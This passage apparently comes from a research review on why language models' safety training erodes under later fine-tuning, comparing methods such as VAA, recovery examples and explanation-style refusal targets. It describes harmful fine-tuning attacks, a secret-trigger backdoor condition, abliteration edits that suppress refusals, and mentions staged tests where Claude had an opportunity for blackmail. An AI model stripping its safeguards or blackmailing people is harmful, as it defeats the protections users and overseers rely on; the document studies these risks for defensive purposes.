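Here, s is the probability that the model's answer will be safe, aᵢ is the probability that token i comes next in a safe answer, and bᵢ is the probability that it comes next in an unsafe one. A negative value pushes the model towards unsafe answers. Suppose that s is 0.9 and that unsafe answers continue with one of four equally likely tokens, so the second sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If safe answers are also split equally among four tokens, the force is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2. If all safe answers continue with the same token, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875, which is more than four times as strong.

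This could explain why Ji and colleagues' models lost their safety faster after training on more safe data, if the extra training made their answers both safer and more uniform. By the same reasoning, a strongly misaligned model should be easy to push back towards safety. Ji and colleagues saw this reverse effect when they trained models on negative film reviews and then on positive ones. Huang and colleagues' experiments with more and less varied safety data were consistent with the formula. They also found that a model that had lost its safe behaviour relearned it faster than it had first learned it, so the earlier training must have left traces.

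### Tracking individual examples

These experiments treat the safety set as a single block. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, followed each safety example separately. At a series of checkpoints during later fine-tuning, they sent the model the example's prompt and had a judge label the answer. HSᵢᵗ is 1 if the answer to example i is harmful at checkpoint t and 0 if it is safe, and HSᵢ⁰ is the value before later fine-tuning. Then

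ForgotNumᵢ = Σₜ I(HSᵢᵗ > HSᵢ⁰),

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the model's answer starts out safe and is then safe, harmful, safe, harmful and harmful at five checkpoints, ForgotNum is 3.

Chen and colleagues count an example as forgotten if its ForgotNum is above zero. This misclassifies some examples. If the aligned model already answers a prompt harmfully, its score cannot rise, so ForgotNum stays at zero and the example counts as robust even though the model never learned it. The threshold is also sensitive to judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, independently each time, 18% of stable examples would count as forgotten over ten checkpoints.

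To find out whether a model forgets the same examples under different conditions, Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning runs at a time. With A₁, A₂ and A₃ as the sets of forgotten examples and N as the size of the safety set, they define

CommonForgot = |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃| / N,

CommonForgotRatio = |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃| / min(|A₁|, |A₂|, |A₃|).

Suppose the safety set has 1,000 examples, the model forgets 300, 350 and 400 of them in the three runs, and 240 are forgotten in all three. CommonForgot is 240/1,000 = 0.24, and the ratio is 240/300 = 0.8. If the model forgot examples at random, the three sets would share only about 42, for a ratio of 0.14. But the ratio expected by chance rises as the model forgets more. If it forgot 90% of the examples in every run, that ratio would be 0.81.

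The first comparison used SST2, the sentiment task, with poison ratios of 0%, 10% and 20%. The model forgot about twice as many examples at 10% and 20% as at 0%, and the overlap was large. Because overlap is measured as a share of the smallest set of forgotten examples, this means that most examples forgotten in benign fine-tuning were also forgotten in harmful fine-tuning. But the larger number forgotten at 10% must therefore include at least about half that were not forgotten at 0%, and a developer who tests a safety set only against benign fine-tuning would miss them.

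The second comparison kept the poison ratio at 10% and varied the task, using SST2, GSM8K and AG News (sorting news articles by topic). The overlap was again substantial, even though each task came with different harmful examples. Developers seldom know what users will train on, but a trial run on one task can help them anticipate which examples would be forgotten on others.

Chen and colleagues also shifted the aligned model's weights slightly and measured the loss on both groups. The loss rose more steeply for the examples the model tended to forget. Since any fine-tuning moves the weights, this helps explain why the model forgets similar examples when fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The result doesn't explain why the model learned those examples less securely.

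### Training more on the vulnerable group

Ordinary alignment minimises the average loss over the safety set. Most examples belong to the robust group, so a model can reach a low average loss while learning the vulnerable examples poorly. Chen and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called VAA.

1. The developer fine-tunes an already aligned model on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples, as a stand-in for a user's data. Examples with a ForgotNum above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the robust group.
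2. The developer then runs the alignment stage with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worse.

Group DRO solves

min over θ, max over groups i, of fᵢ(θ),

where fᵢ is the loss on group i. VAA also prepares the model for the weight changes that later fine-tuning will bring. It uses

fᵢ(θ) = (1 − λ) ℓᵢ(θ) + λ ℓᵢ(θ + εᵢ),

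where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss and εᵢ is a small change to the weights in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. Over the course of training, λ grows from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to answer safely and then learns to do so with disturbed weights.

Each group has a weight qᵢ, the probability that the next training batch comes from it. Both groups start at 0.5, whatever their sizes. The update multiplies each weight by the exponential of the group's loss, scaled by a step size η, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

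qᵢ ← qᵢ exp(η fᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(η fⱼ).

With η = 0.5 and losses of 2 for the vulnerable group and 1 for the robust group, the products are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.359 and 0.5 × e⁰·⁵ = 0.824. Dividing by their sum, 2.183, gives new weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the vulnerable group now supplies about 62% of the batches. Its advantage stops growing as its loss falls towards that of the robust group. In the actual algorithm, each step draws a batch from only one group, and only that group's weight gets the exponential factor. That group's loss is first divided by the probability of drawing the group, which corrects for drawing some groups less often.

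Chen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 safe examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on four tasks with 10% harmful data. They updated all the weights in both stages. The table shows the harmful rate after the second stage, as judged by the BeaverTails moderation model. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions.

| Alignment method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
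|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.9% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| RepNoise | 27.9% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 34.7% | 32.9% |
| Vaccine | 27.7% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Booster | 25.9% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| VAA | 20.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 27.1% | 24.8% |

VAA had the lowest harmful rate on every task, though its advantage was smallest on AlpacaEval, at only 3.4 points. Its average task accuracy was slightly higher than that of supervised fine-tuning. The GSM8K result is weak evidence about useful fine-tuning, because no version of the model solved more than 9% of the mathematics problems. When the SST2 run included no harmful data, the harmful rate was 12.4% for VAA and 23.1% for supervised fine-tuning. At a poison ratio of 20%, the rates were 25.3% and 38.8%. All these harmful rates were measured after fine-tuning, so a safer starting point may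 account for part of the gain.

VAA takes about 1.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, not counting the trial run that sorts the examples. Vaccine takes twice as much as supervised fine-tuning, and Booster takes three times as much. A developer may be able to reuse the sorting for another model. When Chen and colleagues applied the groups they had found with Llama-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, VAA reduced the final harmful rate from 33.1% to 22.1%.

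That transfer does not prove that both models forget the same examples, because VAA also disturbs the weights during training, which could help by itself. On Llama-2 and SST2, the harmful rate was 32.9% with supervised fine-tuning, 26.4% with VAA without the groups, and 20.0% with full VAA, so grouping accounts for about half of the improvement. The groups need not be exact, since swapping 10% of the examples between them raised the rate by only about a point.

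### Harm categories

ForgotNum identifies vulnerable examples but doesn't show what they have in common. To collect better safety data, a developer needs to know whether those examples cluster in certain subjects.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on reasoning and medical tasks. Harmful answers increased in every category, most of all in malware, fraud and political campaigning, which are three of the four categories that Qi and colleagues had found most fragile. The test has few prompts per category, but Qi and colleagues used different models and tasks, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

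Refusals about fraud are among the first to fail, even though fraud is common in public safety datasets. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found that fraud and system intrusion were heavily over-represented, while self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal data were among the rare categories. The companies have not published their own safety data. If those data covered these subjects poorly, more examples would be the obvious remedy, but the public datasets suggest that poor coverage is not the problem for at least fraud.

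Another explanation is that harmful requests in the fragile categories resemble ordinary requests for emails, code, or persuasive writing, except that they ask for fraudulent emails, malware, or campaign messages. Fine-tuning a model to help with the ordinary tasks may therefore weaken its refusals in these categories more than its refusals of requests about violence. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would explain why a category could be fragile even when the safety data covers it well.

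Some evidence suggests that safety training on one category of harm protects against others in the same dataset. *Representation Noising* (2024) tested its defence, RepNoise, by withholding certain BeaverTails harm types from the defence's data and then attacking the model with 1,000 examples of a withheld type. Harm scores stayed between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit content. Because these types overlap, the remaining data may still have covered some of the withheld subjects. The defence failed when the attack used harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' test categories, whose prompts and answers differ from those in BeaverTails.

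A shared mechanism inside the model could explain the transfer between categories. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested for one by pruning, or removing selected weights. The researchers chose the weights using harmful requests from one category, checked by hand that no requests from a second category remained among them, and tested the pruned model on that second category. They concluded that different types of harm depend on the same mechanism, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that general harmful data weakened refusals of malicious code. The conclusion also suggests that a safety set need not contain every possible harm, although pruning is very different from fine-tuning, and the experiment did not measure durability.

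Developers of small safety datasets already try to cover many categories of harm. *STAR-1* (2025), a 1,000-example set for reasoning models, makes variety across eight harm categories its first selection rule. Variety is a sensible precaution against gaps in a model's safety before harmful fine-tuning, but whether it also helps safety withstand that fine-tuning depends on why models forget some examples first.

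### Rarity as a cause

Chen and colleagues describe vulnerable examples as under-represented in the safety data, which would mean the model forgets them because it saw too few like them. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they defined the vulnerable group as the examples the model forgot. The group's small size shows only that the model forgot fewer than half of the examples. The forgotten examples could concern common subjects and be difficult for another reason, such as an ambiguous prompt.

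Chen and colleagues' sampling tests suggest that group size is not the whole explanation. If it were, drawing more often from the smaller group should have solved the problem. When they sampled each group in inverse proportion to its frequency, the harmful rate after fine-tuning on SST2 was 28.6%, which is better than supervised fine-tuning but worse than VAA without groups. VAA's weights, which depend on the loss instead of the count, lowered the rate to 20.0%. Repeating a small number of examples too often may also have led the model to memorise them, so the test does not rule out rarity as one cause.

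Training on the vulnerable group alone gave a rate of 29.3%, compared with 34.0% for the robust group alone, even though the robust group was larger. Which examples are used can therefore matter more than how many. But training on either group alone did worse than training on both with adaptive weights, so a developer should not discard the robust examples.

Researchers could directly test whether rarity makes safety examples easier to forget by training several copies of a model on safety sets of the same total size, with 10, 50 or 200 examples about fraud. They could then fine-tune each copy identically and compare the share of fraud refusals it lost. If the copies with more fraud examples kept more of their refusals, better coverage would be worth the effort. If all the copies lost about the same share, the cause would be the nature of the requests or the responses the model learned to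 give.

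## How the safe response is written

Two safety datasets with the same prompts can train different behaviour, because the developer chooses the response to each prompt. The response can be a stock sentence, the refusal an existing chat model would give, or a paragraph explaining why the request is harmful. Experiments with later fine-tuning suggest that this choice and the point in the response at which the model learns to refuse both affect how well the safety training holds up.

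### The first few tokens

Each token that a language model writes influences the ones that follow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training relies on this as a shortcut, making a refusal very likely in the first few tokens and leaving the model's later predictions almost as they were after pretraining. They call this shallow safety alignment.

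Chat models tend to open their refusals the same way. On 330 harmful test instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues also tested the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, with the start of a refusal already filled in. When the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had learned in pretraining that people who apologise and say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

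The researchers tested whether real safety training works this way by comparing each chat model with its pretrained version on a set of harmful answers, one token at a time. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Ordinary safety data do little to correct this imbalance, because human writers do not produce responses that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates the harmful openings that the reward model would penalise.

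Suppose a shallowly aligned model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.5. The chance of a full harmful answer is 0.0005. If later fine-tuning raises the probability of starting to 0.9 and leaves the probability of completing unchanged, the chance of a full harmful answer rises to 0.45.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. The share of its responses that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the harmful answers, where the aligned model had given those answers the lowest probability. The model's predictions also changed most at these tokens.

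Their explanation of why benign fine-tuning weakens safety is more speculative. Chat models also open helpful answers with stock phrases, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a task dataset usually start straight away. Training on such data produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may disturb the refusal openings as well. Consistent with this, the harmful rate on Samsum, a dialogue summarisation dataset, reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates lowered the final harmful rate on Samsum to 3.8%, compared with 23.4% without this warm-up.

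### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the response. Each of their recovery examples combines a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees x and the first k tokens of h, and is trained to produce r. The harmful answer breaks off abruptly where the refusal begins, so the text makes no sense as prose. This is one reason neither people nor models would normally write it.

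Training minimises

α · E[−log p(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)],

where h≤k stands for the first k tokens of h, and x′ and y′ are a harmless instruction and its answer. The harmful tokens serve only as context. Training raises the probability of the refusal that comes after them and never of the harmful tokens themselves. Half of the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model useful. Its answers come from the same model before this training, so the model practises responding to harmless instructions as it did before. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2.

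The researchers had no access to Meta's safety data, so they could not align Llama-2 from scratch. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further, for ten epochs, on 256 examples, each containing a prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal, mixed with harmless Alpaca instructions. On a test of general helpfulness, the new model won 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% for the original. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were filled in, the new model gave a harmful response 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original.

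The table shows the harmful rate after later fine-tuning, with and without the warm-up. The rate counts only responses that the judge gave the worst score, 5 out of 5.

| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | With recovery examples | Original, warm-up | With recovery examples, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
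| Harmful examples with a secret trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Samsum (benign) | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries (benign) | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K (benign) | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Recovery examples prevented nearly all of the accidental damage from benign tasks. They also helped against 100 harmful examples, but the model still gave the worst kind of answer to more than half of the test prompts. They made little difference against the secret trigger.

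On the benign tasks, the warm-up gave most of the protection that the recovery examples did, without any new safety data. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can use a warm-up, but the recovery examples are more useful for a downloadable model, because its later users may skip the warm-up.

The model with recovery examples had also received ten epochs of safety training that the original model had not, and about half of that training consisted of ordinary refusals. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more safety training of any kind. Giving a second model the same extra training, but with k always at 0, would separate this effect from that of the recovery examples.

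Qi and colleagues also changed the later fine-tuning by limiting how far the probabilities of the first five tokens could move. With a warm-up, this kept the harmful rate at 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. The result supports their view of the opening tokens. However, only whoever runs the fine-tuning can apply the limit.

### Stock refusals as fixed strings

Zhang and colleagues study the wording of refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues study their position. Zhang and colleagues gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails and counted how often each five-word opening occurred in the responses. The most common opening began about 1% of the responses to harmless instructions and over 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

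They call a set of safe responses an outlier mode if it has two properties: the original model would be unlikely to write the responses, and they hardly vary with the prompt. Perplexity measures the first property. For a response r of |r| tokens to a prompt x, it is

exp(−(1/|r|) Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)),

where p comes from the model before safety training. If that model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means that the response is closer to what the model would already write.

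Self-BLEU measures how varied the responses are. BLEU scores a text by how many short word sequences it shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against the others and averages the results, so a set of identical refusals gets 1 and a varied set gets a much lower value. Zhang and colleagues treat 0.5 as the boundary between varied and collapsed responses.

In a first experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B on harmful prompts with one of three kinds of target: a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural response written for each prompt. Within about 100 steps, the model learned to reproduce both fixed sentences almost perfectly, on both the training prompts and new harmful ones. It never reproduced the natural responses as closely. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can memorise any constant sentence but can't be expected to guess the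 exact wording of a response to a prompt it hasn't seen.

The gradients are more informative. Zhang and colleagues used the same model and four harmful prompts to calculate how strongly each kind of target would push the weights of the model's output layer. They compared the direction of each push with that of the fixed refusal using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

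| Target | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal pushed the weights about eight times as hard as the natural responses did, and slightly harder than the arbitrary sentence. An explanation that was the same for every prompt fell in between. Natural responses require only a small change because they are close to what the model would write anyway.

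The measurement used only four prompts, and it tracked how a model learns a refusal, not how it loses one. Huang, Chen and Dong's analysis, in which uniform safe answers make the rebound stronger, gives some theoretical support for a link between the two. Testing whether the link holds in practice would require experiments with a second round of training.

### Explanations as safety targets

Zhang and colleagues write natural targets with a method called NEST, in which they prompt a chat model to analyse how and why an instruction is harmful and to respond accordingly. Most chat models respond to this prompt with stock refusals. With Llama-3, 93.9% of the responses opened with a conventional refusal, and the average length was 36 words. The researchers therefore weakened the chat model's tendency to refuse before generating the targets. Afterwards, only 0.2% of the targets opened with a conventional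 refusal, and the average length was 117 words. They also removed empty or malformed responses and checked samples from each harm category for safety.

The main experiment compares three kinds of target:

- *Stock refusals* come at random from a list of fixed sentences.
- *Chat-model refusals* are the responses that the chat version of the same model gives without special instructions.
- *Explanations* are the NEST targets.

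Each kind also has two variants. In the delayed variant, one sentence of the model's natural output comes before the safe response. The deep variant follows Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. Within each model, the harmful prompts were the same for every kind of target, so the main difference was the targets' wording. The harmful prompts came from Do-Not-Answer for Qwen2.5-7B, SORRY-Bench for Mistral-7B, and BeaverTails for Llama-3-8B. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on only harmless data, 10,000 instructions from Alpaca.

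The table shows the percentage of responses to 520 test prompts that were harmful before and after the later fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. The rise in percentage points is in brackets. A response counts as harmful if it scores at least 3 out of 5.

| Target | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 → 74.8% (25.6) | 23.9 → 86.5% (62.6) | 41.9 → 79.8% (38.0) |
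| Stock, delayed | 31.0 → 71.3% (40.3) | 35.9 → 85.2% (49.4) | 67.5 → 88.1% (20.5) |
| Stock, deep | 64.8 → 76.4% (11.6) | 15.7 → 85.2% (69.4) | 77.4 → 82.0% (4.6) |
| Chat-model refusals | 46.5 → 63.8% (17.3) | 18.3 → 73.2% (54.9) | 37.7 → 68.7% (31.0) |
| Chat-model, delayed | 34.1 → 59.5% (25.5) | 22.1 → 82.5% (60.4) | 70.8 → 87.5% (16.7) |
| Chat-model, deep | 63.6 → 73.8% (10.2) | 18.9 → 74.9% (55.9) | 76.0 → 83.3% (7.3) |
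| Explanations | 28.8 → 58.7% (29.9) | 10.5 → 70.1% (59.6) | 35.1 → 60.6% (25.5) |
| Explanations, delayed | 30.6 → 59.0% (28.4) | 22.3 → 78.1% (55.8) | 66.0 → 81.4% (15.5) |
| Explanations, deep | 36.8 → 68.8% (32.1) | 15.4 → 74.2% (58.8) | 63.8 → 79.5% (15.7) |

Explanations led to the lowest harmful rate after fine-tuning on all three models, 16 to 19 points below stock refusals. However, only Llama-3-8B clearly lost less safety during fine-tuning with explanations than with stock refusals. The harmful rate rose by about the same amount with both on Mistral-7B, and it rose more with explanations on Qwen2.5-7B, which still ended up safer with them because it had started out much safer. A developer who cares about how the released model behaves after fine-tuning should still prefer explanations, but the results do not establish that models generally lose safety more slowly with them.

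Replacing stock refusals with the chat model's own refusals lowered the final rate by 11 to 13 points, more than half of the total improvement. Replacing those refusals with explanations lowered it by another 3 to 8 points, though the 3-point drop, on Mistral-7B, is within the spread between runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct opens half of its responses to harmful instructions with the same words, so varied openings can't fully explain why its refusals held up better than the stock ones. The text after the opening may also matter.

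In eight of nine comparisons, the deep variants ended with a higher harmful rate than the plain version of the same target. On Llama-3-8B, most of the increase was present before the later fine-tuning began. That fine-tuning then raised their harmful rates by only 4.6 to 15.7 points, mainly because the models already answered three quarters of harmful prompts and had little safety left to lose. Zhang and colleagues think that putting unsafe text before the safe response can teach the model to produce unsafe text. Qi and colleagues had started with a chat model that already refused almost all harmful prompts, whereas these models were learning to refuse for the first time, from 1,000 examples. Recovery examples may therefore work better on a model that already has solid safety training than on one that has none.

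Delaying the target response by one sentence helped Qwen2.5-7B when that response was a stock or chat-model refusal. It made the final rate much worse on Llama-3-8B, so it is not dependable either.

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with mathematics. After three epochs on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 60.6% to 16.2% when its safety data used stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% when the data used explanations. In this test, the model trained with explanations both lost less and ended with a higher refusal rate. The damage from Alpaca grew with the number of instructions, which ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. It grew fastest in the middle of that range and then levelled off.

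The researchers also checked immediate safety on Llama-3-8B. Because explanations might only sound safe to a judge, they scored the same responses with Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model. It marked 44.6% of responses as unsafe with stock refusals, 37.5% with chat-model refusals and 35.6% with explanations. Longer refusals did not get better scores from the original judge. Over-refusal rates were similar, ranging from 8.0% to 9.6%.

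Explanations did worse than refusals on one measure. Under a strict standard for specific, usable harmful content, they had the highest rate, at 5.2%, compared with 4.0% for stock refusals and 3.3% for chat-model refusals. These percentages represent only 17 to 27 responses each, so the difference may be due to chance. But Zhang and colleagues also warn that explaining why something is dangerous can alert readers to a danger they didn't know about, which a short refusal would not.

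### What perplexity predicts

If natural wording makes safety last longer, developers might be able to use perplexity to compare possible target responses before training. Responses from the models trained on stock refusals had a perplexity of 38.4 for Llama-3-8B, 30.0 for Mistral-7B and 5.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. With explanations, the figures were 3.6, 2.8 and 2.5.

Within each combination of model and dataset, the correlation between perplexity and the increase in the harmful score was between 0.49 and 0.67, so perplexity accounted for 24% to 45% of the variation in that increase. When Zhang and colleagues pooled all the models and targets, the correlation dropped to 0.28, or 8% of the variation. Lowering perplexity further once it was below about 3 no longer brought a proportional benefit.

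Even the higher correlations need some caution, because a small increase in harmful rate can mean that a model was unsafe from the start. The deep variant of stock refusals on Llama-3-8B had a low perplexity of 3.6 and a small increase, which fits the theory, but its harmful rate was already 77.4% before the later fine-tuning. Cases like this strengthen the correlation without showing that natural wording protects a model.

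Perplexity also depends on the length of the response. Suppose that a refusal opens with five tokens that each have a probability of 1/1,000, and that every later token has a probability of 1/3. Its perplexity is 12.8 at 20 tokens and 4.0 at 100 tokens, although the opening is identical. Refusals averaged 17 words in the model trained on stock refusals and 71 words in the one trained on explanations, so length may explain part of the gap in perplexity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of length, variety, probability and relevance to the prompt. They recommend using perplexity to screen targets, but not as a replacement for a safety test.

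### Preference pairs from the model's own responses

A developer can have a model write its own targets instead of taking them from another model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DPO. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. A reward model scored each response for helpfulness (r), and a cost model scored it for harm (c), with c below zero meaning safe.

The method picks the safe response with the lowest product r · c as the preferred response. A helpful and clearly safe answer with r = 4 and c = −3 scores −12, while a short refusal with r = 0.5 and c = −5 scores −2.5, so the method picks the helpful answer. If there are unsafe responses, the most harmful one becomes the rejected response. The method skips a prompt if none of the 50 responses is safe enough. This removed 34% of the prompts for Alpaca-7B and about 11% for the other two models, and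 these may be the prompts on which the models most needed training.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the ready-made preference pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. They then fine-tuned all the models on Alpaca's benign instructions.

| Model and source of the pairs | After DPO | After benign fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, dataset | 0.06% | 75.4% | 75.3 points |
| Mistral-7B, own responses | 0.2% | 71.3% | 71.1 points |
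| Alpaca-7B, dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% | 20.5 points |
| Alpaca-7B, own responses | 58.1% | 84.4% | 26.3 points |
| Vicuna-7B, dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% | 41.0 points |
| Vicuna-7B, own responses | 3.5% | 45.8% | 42.3 points |

After DPO on the dataset's pairs, Mistral-7B gave only one harmful response in three runs of 520 prompts. After further training on harmless instructions, which was not meant as an attack, it gave harmful responses to three quarters of the same prompts. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a safety test right after alignment and still lose most of its safety in later fine-tuning.

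Pairs made from the model's own responses lowered the final rate by only 2 to 4 points, and two of the three models lost slightly more safety with them. The benefit also does not clearly depend on which model wrote the responses. Alpaca-7B had generated the dataset's pairs, so it learned from responses much like its own in both conditions, yet its improvement was close to Vicuna's.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues chose the preferred response in four ways from the same pool of Alpaca-7B responses, so only the selection method varied.

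| Preferred response | After DPO | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Safe, lowest product of reward and cost | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Safe, at random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Safe, highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |

This is the best evidence that perplexity itself matters. The model trained on the least natural safe responses started out slightly safer than the one trained on the most natural, but ended up 7 points less safe. The more elaborate method, which also considers helpfulness, did no better than choosing safe responses at random. These rates are far below those for Alpaca-7B in the previous table, which suggests a different training setup, so only comparisons within each table are reliable.

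### Refusals against BeaverTails' safe responses

None of these models was later fine-tuned on harmful examples. Liu and colleagues did include such examples, in an experiment that at first seems to show the opposite. Before testing their method for selecting safety data, they aligned Llama-2-7B separately on two complete datasets, one of 11,604 prompts with safe responses from BeaverTails and the other of 5,018 prompts with refusals. They then fine-tuned the models for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, with a growing share of harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table shows the harmful rate after this fine-tuning.

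| Poison ratio | BeaverTails' safe responses | Refusal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 60.5% | 14.1% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 19.1% |
| 20% | 64.8% | 40.1% |
| 30% | 65.1% | 54.0% |

The refusal set gave better results throughout, but harmful data quickly weakened its effect. It led by 55 points after benign fine-tuning and by 11 when 300 of the 1,000 examples were harmful.

The two sets also differ in their prompts, the source of their responses and their quality checks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The difference in size probably matters little, since a random half of the refusal set still gave harmful rates of 3.4% after benign fine-tuning and 56.6% at a poison ratio of 30%, both lower than with the whole of the much larger BeaverTails set.

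The content of the BeaverTails responses is a more likely cause. The pairs marked safe include refusals, ordinary answers and some mislabelled harmful answers. A model trained on them learns many ways to answer provocative questions, some of which are risky when the question is worse. Liu and colleagues measured the harmful rate only after the later fine-tuning, so the BeaverTails model may already have been unsafe before it. In that case, its 57.5% harmful rate would reflect poor immediate safety more than poor durability.

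The refusal set is also unlikely to consist of stock sentences. Its name, RepNoise-Refusal, links it to the paper *Representation Noising*. For that paper, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote new responses to harmful BeaverTails questions, and the researchers kept those that a classifier judged safe. The responses could be refusals or explanations of why an answer would be harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat usually opens with a stock phrase but then keeps writing. The refusal that Qi and colleagues use as an example is 325 tokens long.

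If the set has this origin, it resembles the chat-model refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the chat version of a model wrote the training targets for its pretrained version. Those refusals did much better than fixed sentences. The experiment tested nothing like the BeaverTails responses. The two findings would then be compatible, because full refusals from a related chat model can both last longer than fixed sentences and protect a model better than a mixture of answers that annotators marked as safe.

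"Refusal" covers very different responses in other datasets too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a widely used safety-tuning dataset and found that most of the refusals included a reason. A result about "refusal data" may therefore be weak evidence about responses that only apologize.

A model aligned only on refusals might also refuse harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues' figures don't measure. Their refusal-trained model scored higher on GSM8K than the BeaverTails model after benign fine-tuning (16.3% against 11.5%), but GSM8K is a mathematics test and contains nothing that a cautious model would refuse.

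### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Other researchers also train models to give reasons, but have tested them under different conditions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) had GPT-4o answer 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals that give a fuller justification.

 

The models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* still refused 91% to 97% of harmful prompts after their weights were edited to suppress refusals. This edit involves no training on new examples, so the result does not directly apply to fine-tuning.

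Anthropic has applied a similar idea to its assistant, Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* describes training Claude on documents about its constitution, the written principles it should follow, and on conversations that apply those principles to difficult questions. Anthropic concludes that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. The tests mostly measured Claude's own conduct in staged situations, such as an opportunity for blackmail, rather than whether it refused harmful requests.

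The evidence on whether alignment survives later training is limited and second-hand. According to an outside summary of *Teaching Claude Why*, versions of Claude that were better aligned before reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout it. Anthropic ran that training and was not trying to remove the aligned behaviour, so it was a much milder test than fine-tuning on harmful examples.

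## Similarity between the safety data and the later task

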